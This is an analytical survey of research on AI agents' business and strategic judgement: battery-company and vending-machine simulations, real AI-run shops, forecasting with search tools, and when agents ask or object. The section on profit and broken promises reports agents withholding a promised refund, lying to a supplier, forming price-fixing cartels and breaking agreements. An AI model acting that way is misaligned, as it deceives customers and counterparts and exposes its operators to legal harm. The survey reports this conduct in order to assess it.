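A before-and-after comparison is also evidence against the idea that more training of this kind makes code less acceptable. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company trained from Kimi K3, an existing model, using further reinforcement learning.

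| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, before the extra training | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2, after the extra training | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gain | 5.8 points | 6.2 points |

The gain was about as large on the version with stricter design requirements. But FrontierCode's score combines correctness with quality, so SWE-2 may have improved only because more of its code worked. To test whether design also improved, researchers could train one copy of a model on tests alone and another on tests plus maintainers' criteria. Maintainers would then review patches from both copies and the original model, looking only at those that pass the tests. If they accepted fewer from the first copy than from the original, training on tests alone would have made the model's design choices worse. If they accepted more than from the original only for the second copy, the model could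 learn better design but needed a reward for it.

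## Do AI agents make good strategic and business decisions?

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) defines strategic decisions as commitments that shape long-term performance, such as entering a market or funding years of research. Managers make these decisions with incomplete information and can only partly undo them. The results depend on much else besides the decision, and they normally arrive late, much as a badly designed program may pass its tests and cause no trouble for months. Researchers therefore often test strategy in simulations, where a year passes in minutes.

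### Managing a battery company

Allen and McDonald ran 34 language models through Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. The company gets about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology with few buyers so far.

Each year, the model received the sales figures, customer preferences and market news that a human player would see. It replied with 14 numbers and an explanation. For each technology, it forecast sales, set a price and divided research money among five kinds of improvement, such as faster charging. A program entered the numbers, so the model didn't have to operate any tools. The study therefore measures strategic judgement and very little of the model's ability to carry out its decisions.

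The main difficulty is timing. Around year four, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery, whatever the player does. Supercapacitors can more than replace the lost revenue, but only after years of sustained research, which lowers profit in the meantime. Players who ignore supercapacitors end up with a shrinking company, while those who invest too much too early run out of money. The company also fires a manager whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or who makes a loss three years in a row.

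Models might have seen the teaching materials in training, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its technologies and its markets. Four of six models could explain in detail how to win the simulation under its real name, but none could under the new one.

The score combines three results:

score = (profit + total revenue + final supercapacitor revenue) / 3

Each result is scaled from 0 (the worst run) to 1 (the best). Profit and total revenue cover the whole game, while supercapacitor revenue covers only the last year because it is meant to indicate the company's prospects.

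### Protecting the old business

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. But several stronger models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students.

These newer models kept making the mistake of protecting the established battery and neglecting supercapacitors. GPT-5 stopped supercapacitor research, citing its "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". The models that did this made good profits but earned little from the new technology. The company fired some of them early, which reduced their total revenue, but the pattern was similar in an easier version where it couldn't fire them.

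The students are only a rough comparison. They played unsupervised for an hour or two, and some of the later students may have used AI. They were also taking a course on innovation, so they probably expected the new technology to matter.

o3-mini's win is weaker evidence of good strategy than it seems. It often invested very little in supercapacitors and succeeded largely because its cautious pricing kept it from being fired. In the easier version, its ranking dropped and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, came first. The decline among newer models was therefore not universal, and the study includes no models released in 2026.

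The ranking also depends on what the company wants. The instructions didn't tell the models whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. In this invented example, changing the weights reverses the order of two managers:

| | Profit | Total revenue | Supercapacitor revenue | Score with equal weights | Score if profit counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
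| Manager B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

GPT-5 might have treated profit as its goal. To check, Allen and McDonald told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so a misunderstood goal explains little of their poor performance. o3-mini did much worse because it spent too heavily on supercapacitors and the company fired it sooner.

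### When models don't follow their own reasoning

GPT-5's explanation matched its strategy, so the error was in its reasoning. A model can also reason correctly and then fail to act on its conclusion. This knowing-doing gap matters for safety because a model may call an action harmful and take it anyway, but the gap is easier to measure in a simple game.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward, and tries to earn as much as possible. Like the battery company's manager, the player must decide when to use a familiar option and when to try one that might be better. A standard method, called UCB, gives each option a value:

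value = average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played, n is how often the player has chosen that option, and c sets how much to favour exploration. Suppose that after 100 rounds, one option has given an average reward of 0.6 over 80 tries and another has given 0.5 over four. With c = 1, their values are 0.84 and 1.57. The player should choose the second option because little is known about it after four tries.

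Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to work through this method and act on the result. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even then, it chose the best option by this method only 21% of the time, and instead chose the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time. So it reasoned correctly and acted accordingly in only about 18% of its decisions.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma models on the rewards from their own choices. This narrowed the gap, and the models explored more and earned more, but they still explored too little. Making a model try every option once at the start helped greatly. The models' main weakness was therefore failing to collect information, which they used fairly well once they had it.

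This is direct evidence that training a model to act can improve its decisions, at least in the kind of game it trained on. It doesn't show that the improvement extends to business strategy, where rewards are slow and there is no list of options to choose from. Gemma 2 is an old model, and the 87% and 21% figures may not apply to current ones. The newer models in Back Bay Battery seem to have had a different problem, because they argued for neglecting supercapacitors and then neglected them. But Allen and McDonald didn't measure how often each year's numbers followed from the explanation.

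### Running a vending machine

Back Bay Battery requires a few numbers a year, while Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* requires an agent to run an entire business, though a much simpler one. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, gives the agent a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent must negotiate with suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds to the original Vending-Bench. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

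The balances have risen quickly. The first three figures below come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the rest come from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

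GPT-6 Astra earned more than four times as much as GPT-5.2. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is larger than the two models' margins of error combined, but smaller differences on the leaderboard mean little. For example, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, while the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone is about $2,100.

A higher balance can come from better decisions or from fewer mistakes in carrying them out. In late 2024, the mistakes were often basic. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, reports that models struggled to carry out several actions in sequence. One Claude model tried to contact the FBI after wrongly concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. Better pricing would not have saved that business, because the model managing it had lost track of what was happening.

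Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in mid-2025, revealed more errors of judgement. A Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks, choosing the stock and prices and handling orders. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because of a discount scheme. According to technews, Claudius gave products away and turned down good deals. It also claimed to have a body, a factual error rather than a bad business decision.

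Another kiosk, at the Wall Street Journal, failed because it chose stock badly and trusted customers too much. It started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The agent could evidently place orders, but it chose items that a vending business had little reason to stock. Reporters also talked it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

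Some of these errors may have been knowing-doing gaps. If someone had asked the model whether a shop should give away all its stock, it would probably have said no. Researchers could test this by describing each situation to a fresh copy of the model and asking what the shopkeeper should do. If the copy gives good advice, the original model had the knowledge but did not apply it while running the shop.

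Andon Labs reported that, by the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit. The simulated gains therefore carried over to a similar real business, although Andon Labs' account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than more reliable execution.

### Profit and broken promises

Vending-Bench's score counts only money, so an agent can raise it by cheating people. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. In other simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

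Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran neighbouring vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors but soon broke the agreement by selling below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money.

These models made statements to other people that didn't match their actions, apparently to make more money. This is unlike the gap that Schmied and colleagues found, where Gemma failed to follow its own reasoning.

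Whether such choices are good business depends on their later consequences. If refusing a $2 refund creates a 10% chance of losing a customer who would bring in $30 of profit, the refusal saves $2 but costs the shop $3 on average, so it should pay the refund. In a simulation where customers never stay away, complain or sue, refusing will look like the better decision. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, and a fine could be far larger than a vending machine's profit. A high balance may therefore include gains from decisions that would damage a real company.

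### Businesses with real customers

In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks. But by September both businesses were losing money, and Slashdot's headline described the shop as having no customers and nothing useful to buy.

High rents and staff costs contributed to the losses, and Andon Labs had signed at least the café's lease before handing over control. The café could therefore lose money even if the agent ran it well, because the location was too expensive. The shop's poor selection is better evidence of weak judgement, if the agent chose what to sell. Andon Labs sees clear improvement whenever it installs a better model and expects both businesses to become profitable.

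Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out in December 2026, goes further by letting agents choose the business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 per company. The agents had bank accounts, payment systems, web hosting and email, but no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to sell something that people couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

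All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten every model. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing but spent only $65 per business on advertising.

The agents had the skill to open their businesses, but the experiment was too short to show whether their ideas were bad. New companies often pay for advertising before they make sales, and these had just over three days. Fifteen businesses are also a small sample. If each had a 10% chance of making a profit in that time, all 15 would still fail about 21% of the time. A high success rate is unlikely, though, because if each had more than about an 18% chance, all 15 would fail less than 5% of the time.

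### What a simulation can prove

Nobody can know what would have happened to a real company if its managers had chosen differently, but a player can restart a simulation from the same point and make different choices. In the Back Bay Battery simulation, the same decisions always produce the same results, so any difference between two runs comes from the player's choices.

But the simulation's designers decided which choices succeed. In Back Bay Battery, supercapacitors pay off for a player who invests enough at the right time. Many promising technologies never pay off, and GPT-5's caution would look wise if supercapacitors were one of them. The simulation can show that GPT-5 chose badly in this scenario, but not that it is too cautious in general.

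A better test would include many versions of the game, some where the new technology succeeds and others where it fails, with realistic clues about which is more likely. If the versions were balanced, a model that always invests would do no better than one that never does, and only a model that read the clues well would beat both. Allen and McDonald themselves call for families of scenarios to test whether a model's strategic ability generalises.

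Success in a simulation shows that a model can make good decisions when the simulation includes the important causes and consequences. Simulations of a vending machine business can come close to this, because sales quickly follow decisions and most of the costs are known. Entering a new market is harder to simulate, because a company may not even know who its competitors will be.

### Can language models do strategy at all?

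In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) argues that language models cannot do strategy in the full sense because they learn from text and favour the ideas that appear in it most often. This makes them good at summarising a market, applying a standard framework or combining familiar ideas. But a company gains a lasting advantage only from a strategy that its rivals haven't adopted, and McBride argues that the best of these usually contradict what most people in the industry believe.

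McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2006, experts expected a good phone to have physical keys, a removable battery, a plastic screen, simple software and a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five. McBride thinks that a language model trained on the writing of the time would have designed a better BlackBerry. He argues that telling the model to ignore conventional wisdom would not have helped, because it would not have identified which parts to ignore.

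The iPhone example is vulnerable to outcome bias, because the phone's designers would look reckless for breaking so many conventions if it had failed. To show that people have an ability that models lack, researchers would need to compare how often people and models pick unpopular ideas that work, and how often they pick ones that fail. McBride acknowledges that no benchmark measures this.

His explanation also fits learning from text better than it fits reinforcement learning, which can favour choices that are rare in human writing. AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to go well beyond its human-made examples, but it had a program to check its proofs, and no equivalent program exists for checking strategies.

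In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays from a debate, the strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. He suggests testing models on forecasts, such as how a product launch will turn out, and combining the models with large-scale search. One agent could propose a plan, another could criticise it, and others could predict how competitors and customers would respond. He notes that experienced investors rated AI-written business plans above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But the investors rated only the plans, and Si and colleagues found that an idea's ratings can fall sharply after someone carries it out.

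Teppo Felin, another contributor, replies that models learn from the past, whereas strategy requires new theories about the future. He expects that a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was on trial for arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun, would have produced answers that contradicted Galileo. Csaszar answers that people also learn only from the past, and that an AI doesn't have to think like a person to find a good strategy.

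Part of the disagreement is about what counts as strategy. McBride accepts that it is a collection of abilities rather than a single skill. The journal's introduction to the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, divides strategy into four levels by the question a manager has to answer. The evidence fits these levels roughly as follows:

| Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| What will happen if current trends continue? | Machine-learning models have beaten human decision-makers at predicting how stock markets react to acquisitions |
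| What will happen if we take a familiar action? | Agents set prices and order stock well enough to run a vending machine at a profit |
| What would happen if we tried something new to us? | Some models beat the average MBA student in Back Bay Battery, while several stronger ones did not |
| What new kind of business would solve this problem? | All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money within 77 hours |

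So AI already does some strategic work, and McBride's claim is best understood as a claim about the last level. The introduction also separates what AI can do from what companies will let it do. It predicts that companies will hand over decisions where they can measure results, limit the damage and hold someone accountable, even if the AI reasons better about other decisions.

Felin's thought experiment could be run as a real test. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date, with the earliest cutoff before 1913. Researchers could give such a model several strategies that companies were considering at the time and ask which would succeed. They would already know the answer, but the model could not have read it. Failure would prove little, because these models are small and were trained on limited text. But if a model regularly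 picked successful strategies that most experts of the time had rejected, Felin and McBride would find it hard to explain.

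## Does giving the same model tools and more freedom improve its decisions?

Felin's thought experiment needs strategies whose results are already known. Forecasting questions are easier to collect, because events settle many of them within weeks or months. A researcher can ask a model how likely an event is, let the same model search the news before answering again, and compare both answers with what happened. Because the model stays the same, this comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether tools and freedom improve a model's decisions.

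A forecast is only part of a decision, but a company that misjudges whether a rival will launch a product next month will struggle to choose well, whatever its goals.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores:

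- 0.04 if the event happens, because (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 0.64 if it doesn't, because (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If an event has an 80% chance, forecasting 80% scores 0.16 on average, while forecasting 100% scores 0.20. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the score is a reasonable measure of decision quality.

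### Forecasts with and without search

ForecastBench is a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In its first results, the best language model did not use search, and adding a search step reduced accuracy, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025).

They suspected that the searches were too simple, so they tested their own system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, on 498 ForecastBench questions. In a fixed search, the model wrote three queries, received the results and had to answer. In a free search, it could use each result to decide what to look for next.

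| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Weaker search provider, fixed | 0.1217 |
| Weaker search provider, free | 0.1182 |
| Stronger search provider, fixed | 0.1174 |
| Stronger search provider, free | 0.1140 |

Tools and freedom both improved the score. Fixed searches raised it by 0.0056 with the stronger provider but only 0.0013 with the weaker one. Letting the agent follow up added about 0.0034 with either provider, but this also allowed it to run more searches, so part of that gain may come from reading more.

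The effect was much larger on live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price shows how likely traders think the event is. On 64 markets that closed within two weeks in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search, close to the market's 0.1111. Without search it scored 0.3609, worse than always answering 50%. Nobody knew the outcomes when the system made these forecasts, so its searches could not have revealed them.

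When a model forecasts past events, its searches can leak information about the outcome, because an old page may contain later news. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information this way, but removing every suspicious forecast barely changed the score.

Newer tests reduce the risk by letting agents search archives of dated news. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, a date after the models' training data ended. They converted Brier scores into an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The table shows five of the models.

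| Model | No tools | News archive and screened web search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | +4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | +2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 | +1.5 |

All eight models improved, by 3.4 points on average. About four-fifths of the gain came from the archive alone, which contains nothing saved after the forecast date, so leaks can't explain most of the improvement. On the 54 questions with a matching prediction market, every model did worse than the market when it couldn't search, but six came close to the market or slightly beat it when they could.

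*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that tools improved the forecasts of 12 models on 230 events. GPT-5.5's most likely outcome was correct 58% of the time with tools, compared with 44% without them. All 12 models still did worse than the market, whose favourite was correct 65% of the time, although traders may have used information that was missing from the models' archive.

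In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of the best systems that search were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, and it doesn't show how much the tools contributed because the systems differ in much more than their access to tools. Most entrants are far from superforecaster level. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than an entrant who copied the market price.

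### Finding evidence and weighing it

A model with a search engine might forecast better because it knows more or because it reasons better about what it knows. Much of the gain clearly comes from knowing more. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it (lower is better). Telling the system the market price, without letting it search, improved its score to 0.103. This closed about 42% of the gap without giving the model any more freedom.

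Ye and colleagues had each model forecast the same events on several dates. As the events approached, the forecasts improved when the models had tools, but hardly improved when they didn't. With tools, the forecasts improved about ten times as much between two dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared as when little had.

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more directly in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Four models answered about 1,400 questions twice, once after doing their own research in a stored copy of the web, and once without searching, using research summaries that were the same for every model.

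| Model | Brier score with own research | Brier score with shared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better when both had the same evidence. Opus's lead therefore came from the evidence it found. Finding that evidence still takes judgement, because a good researcher has to work out which missing fact would change the answer. Letting models search can therefore change which one makes the best decisions.

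The shared summaries came from a different research system, so we can't tell from this experiment whether gathering evidence made Opus better at weighing it. Giving Opus's search results to a fresh copy of the model, as proposed earlier, would test that.

Finding the right evidence is often not enough for an accurate forecast. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of Opus's least accurate forecasts, and the experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In one, Opus gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian lecturers' union would strike for at least a week. It treated the union president's statement that the next phase would be "total" as a commitment rather than a bargaining position, although the president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide when to strike. A more accurate system, which took into account that the negotiations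 were making progress, gave 30%, and no such strike took place.

Wang and colleagues also found that search can make forecasts worse. Averaged across the eight models, search moved 41 questions from worse than a 50% guess to better, and 11 from better to worse. Another 76 were worse than a 50% guess with or without search. Search helped when the decisive fact was already public, such as a split vote at a central bank. It hurt when models relied on a specific launch date from social media instead of a newer official statement. In another case, every published forecast of a film's opening was too high, so more searching only found more support for the same mistake.

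### Judgement supplied by the scaffold

People can also improve how a system weighs evidence by changing the software around the model. Alur and colleagues ran ten copies of their forecaster on each question and averaged the answers, which scored 0.1140 (lower is better). A supervising model that read all ten forecasts and wrote its own did worse, at 0.1168, partly because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. A supervisor that could search for facts to settle disagreements scored 0.1125. But the system used this supervisor's answer only when the supervisor was highly confident and otherwise kept the average, so search may not account for all of the improvement.

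A simple formula helped more than either supervisor. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the final step moves them towards 0 or 100%:

log(new odds) = √3 × log(old odds)

This formula turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. It improved the score by 0.0064, from 0.1140 to 0.1076, compared with an improvement of 0.0090 from the best search method. The models had found useful evidence but drawn overly cautious conclusions from it, and people corrected this with a one-line formula that contains no information about any event.

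*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests a system in which the model revises a written belief as it receives search results. The system beat the leading methods of the time on 400 past ForecastBench questions. A version that calculated its updates with Bayes' rule, using the model's own estimates of the strength of each piece of evidence, was less accurate.

Bot builders seem to agree that these choices matter. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* compared 39 developers' answers with their tournament results and concluded that the scaffold makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

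### When more tools or more thought don't help

Tools can be wasteful as well as misleading. In 2025, Cheng Qian and colleagues described "tool overuse", in which a model calls a tool for something it could have worked out itself. When they trained models to tell which steps needed a tool, the models used tools 24% less and performed more than 37% better.

In the newer forecasting tests, some models search too little. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight models Wang and colleagues tested. When it could search, it read less than one page per question and improved less than most of the others. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most pages and improved the most. Across the eight models, the correlation between pages read and improvement was 0.83.

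However, the number of searches is a poor measure of good research. In Ye and colleagues' test, how much a model searched correlated only weakly with how much it improved as an event approached (0.31). The amount of new evidence it wrote down correlated more strongly with improvement (0.74). Both sets of correlations are rough because they come from only eight and 12 models.

Search can also make forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 232 questions dated 1 March 2026, and it scored 54.1 on the index without the archive and 52.6 with it. This earlier version of the test capped research at 20 tool calls, which may have left the model with a few misleading articles and no chance to check them.

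A weak model may get little from tools until it learns to use them. Ye and colleagues gave search tools to Qwen3-30B, a small model from 2025, and it forecast worse than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. They then trained it on records of a larger model's research. Afterwards it made more than twice as many tool calls and forecast slightly better than that baseline. The training may also have taught it to state more sensible probabilities, so better searching may not explain the whole gain.

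Thinking for longer has limits too. In 2025, Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues studied 4,018 attempts at software problems from SWE-bench Verified. They called it overthinking when a model reasoned at length instead of running the code and looking at the result. Attempts with more overthinking succeeded less often, and reasoning models overthought more than other models. Choosing the attempt with less overthinking raised performance by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%, which suggests that the pattern wasn't only due to hard problems causing both long reasoning and failure.

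The problem looks milder in a newer test, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort on a long forecasting task. Accuracy rose with effort up to the second-highest level, and the highest level brought no further gain. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so the extra reasoning did not replace action. Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 rate research pitches, but that may be because it had nothing to look up in that task.

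Wang (2026) argues in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* that a forecaster should first decide whether a question needs reasoning. On 16 sets of ForecastBench questions, a method based on how often similar changes had happened scored 0.1841, while an imitation of a multi-agent forecasting system scored 0.2054. This is weak evidence about real agents because the study used simple fixed programs in place of language models.

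### What long runs do to decisions

A long task gives an agent more chances to gather evidence but also to make mistakes. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied the mistakes alone by designing a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

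Small errors matter a great deal in such a task. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is:

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. So an agent can fail a long project even if all its decisions about direction are sound.

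In practice the steps were not independent. The models became less accurate as the run went on, although no step was harder than the first. Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. They found that the more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. They called this effect self-conditioning, and it also affected larger models.

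When models reasoned before each answer, their earlier errors did not lead to more errors. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate after a history full of errors as after a clean one. Most leading models now reason this way, so simple errors of this kind should be less likely to cause further errors.

An agent's errors of judgement may carry over into its later decisions. In FutureSim, agents receive three months of news one day at a time and update their forecasts on 330 questions. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat explanations and lessons in their own notes as established facts, then make overconfident forecasts because of them. These agents were all using their highest level of reasoning. The researchers give examples of this behaviour but don't report how common it is.

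They also ran an experiment much like Sinha's edited histories. Five agents began with the poor forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus, and could change them as news arrived. The agents received feedback throughout that the forecasts were scoring badly. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, but by the end none of the five had reached the score for making no forecasts. Replacing a mistaken belief about an election is harder for a reasoning model than adding up numbers again, because the model must first notice that its reasons for the belief were weak.

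GPT-5.5 forecast more accurately when it started fresh. Its top answer was right 31.2% of the time when it researched each question separately on the day before the answer became known, compared with 24.8% after it had updated its forecasts for three months. Sticking to old forecasts explains at most part of this difference, since the agent in the three-month run also had to divide its effort among hundreds of questions.

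However, all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without memory did worse, because erasing it also removed useful evidence and what they had learned from earlier mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' test, a notebook carried from one date to the next improved the forecasts of six models and worsened those of the other six. Its clearest benefit was to lower costs by a median of 24% among the five proprietary models.

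### How much of the judgement lies in the environment?

Forecasting agents may wait weeks to learn that they were wrong, but a programming agent often finds out in seconds because its program fails to run. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) studied how three agents recovered from such errors while turning graphic designs into working web pages. In 96 runs, the agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors, or 70.3%.

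| Type of error | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Program failed to build | 11 of 11 |
| Syntax error in the code | 30 of 33 |
| Failed tool call | 278 of 419 |
| Wrong configuration | 1 of 6 |

The agents did best when the error message identified the fault. If a compiler reports a missing bracket on line 40, the agent needs the skill to carry out the fix but very little judgement.

Gupta and Chandwani credit much of the recovery to automatic checks that tell an agent what failed and what to do next. But they didn't run the same agent without the checks, so the 70.3% figure doesn't show that the checks caused the recoveries. Codex, which had no such checks, recovered from 74% of its errors, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which had them, together recovered from about 67% of theirs.

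It doesn't show that the checks were useless either. Codex previewed its pages in only five of 34 runs and published a page in 21, whereas Gemini CLI did both in all 30 runs. If an agent doesn't open a preview, it doesn't see the errors the preview would reveal, so those errors can't lower its recovery rate.

Some of the agents' good habits also came from human experts, who had written instructions to inspect the design first and preview the page before major changes. In seven runs without these instructions, the agents produced only two pages that could go online. Codex's average score for checking its work was 1.00 out of 5 without the instructions and 2.67 with them, but it made only two runs in each condition.

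Even with the instructions, all three agents scored lowest on collecting the design's shared colours, fonts and spacing before building the page, at 1.66 to 2.88 out of 5. Skipping this step may not produce an error message, because a page with slightly inconsistent buttons still loads normally.

Researchers could measure the environment's contribution by giving the same agent a detailed error message, a simple notice of failure or no message. They could also plant mistakes that no automatic check detects, such as a page that doesn't use the shared colours, and count how many the agent finds before it says the work is complete.

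## Do capable agents know when to stop, ask or refuse?

An agent must often choose between carrying on and stopping, as when it decides whether a web page is finished. It may also need to ask what the user meant, reject a request that makes no sense, or leave a task undone because finishing it would hurt someone. This restraint is part of judgement, but task scores rarely measure it. Benchmark designers try to make every task clear, possible and permitted, so an agent that never asks or refuses loses no marks.

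### Asking about an unclear request

A question saves work if the agent has misunderstood the request and wastes the user's time if it hasn't. In simplified form, an agent should ask when:

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If a question takes the user two minutes to answer and a wrong guess would waste an hour of their time, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a one-in-30 chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would waste only four minutes, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. To know when to ask, an agent therefore has to estimate both how likely it is to be wrong and how much damage an error would do.

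In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested coding agents on software problems with some of the details removed. The agents did better when they could ask a simulated user for the missing details, and they used the answers well. Their main weakness was that they were poor at telling which requests had details missing, and so when they needed to ask.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. On the most complex tasks, it did so more often than users interrupted it. We would expect this pattern from an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty. But the number of questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, or how often the agent guessed when it should have asked.

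Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may teach models little about asking questions. If nobody can answer during training, asking a question uses up time and can't raise the score.

### Rejecting a false premise

Some requests need an objection rather than a question. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) describes a test of about 155 nonsensical questions. One was how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Gemini objected at first but then accepted both as signs of a team's engineering culture. Another model graded the answers, and Gostev read many of them himself.

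The latest Claude models objected most often, while the GPT and Gemini models of early 2026 went along with about half of the questions. Newer releases from OpenAI and Google were not reliably better than older ones, and extra reasoning sometimes made a model worse. GPT-5.4 often questioned the premise in one line, then spent many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway.

Gostev suspects that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and given them little practice at recognising tasks they shouldn't solve. In his own work, when he sent an agent an instruction meant for a different project, it started on the job instead of pointing out the mistake.

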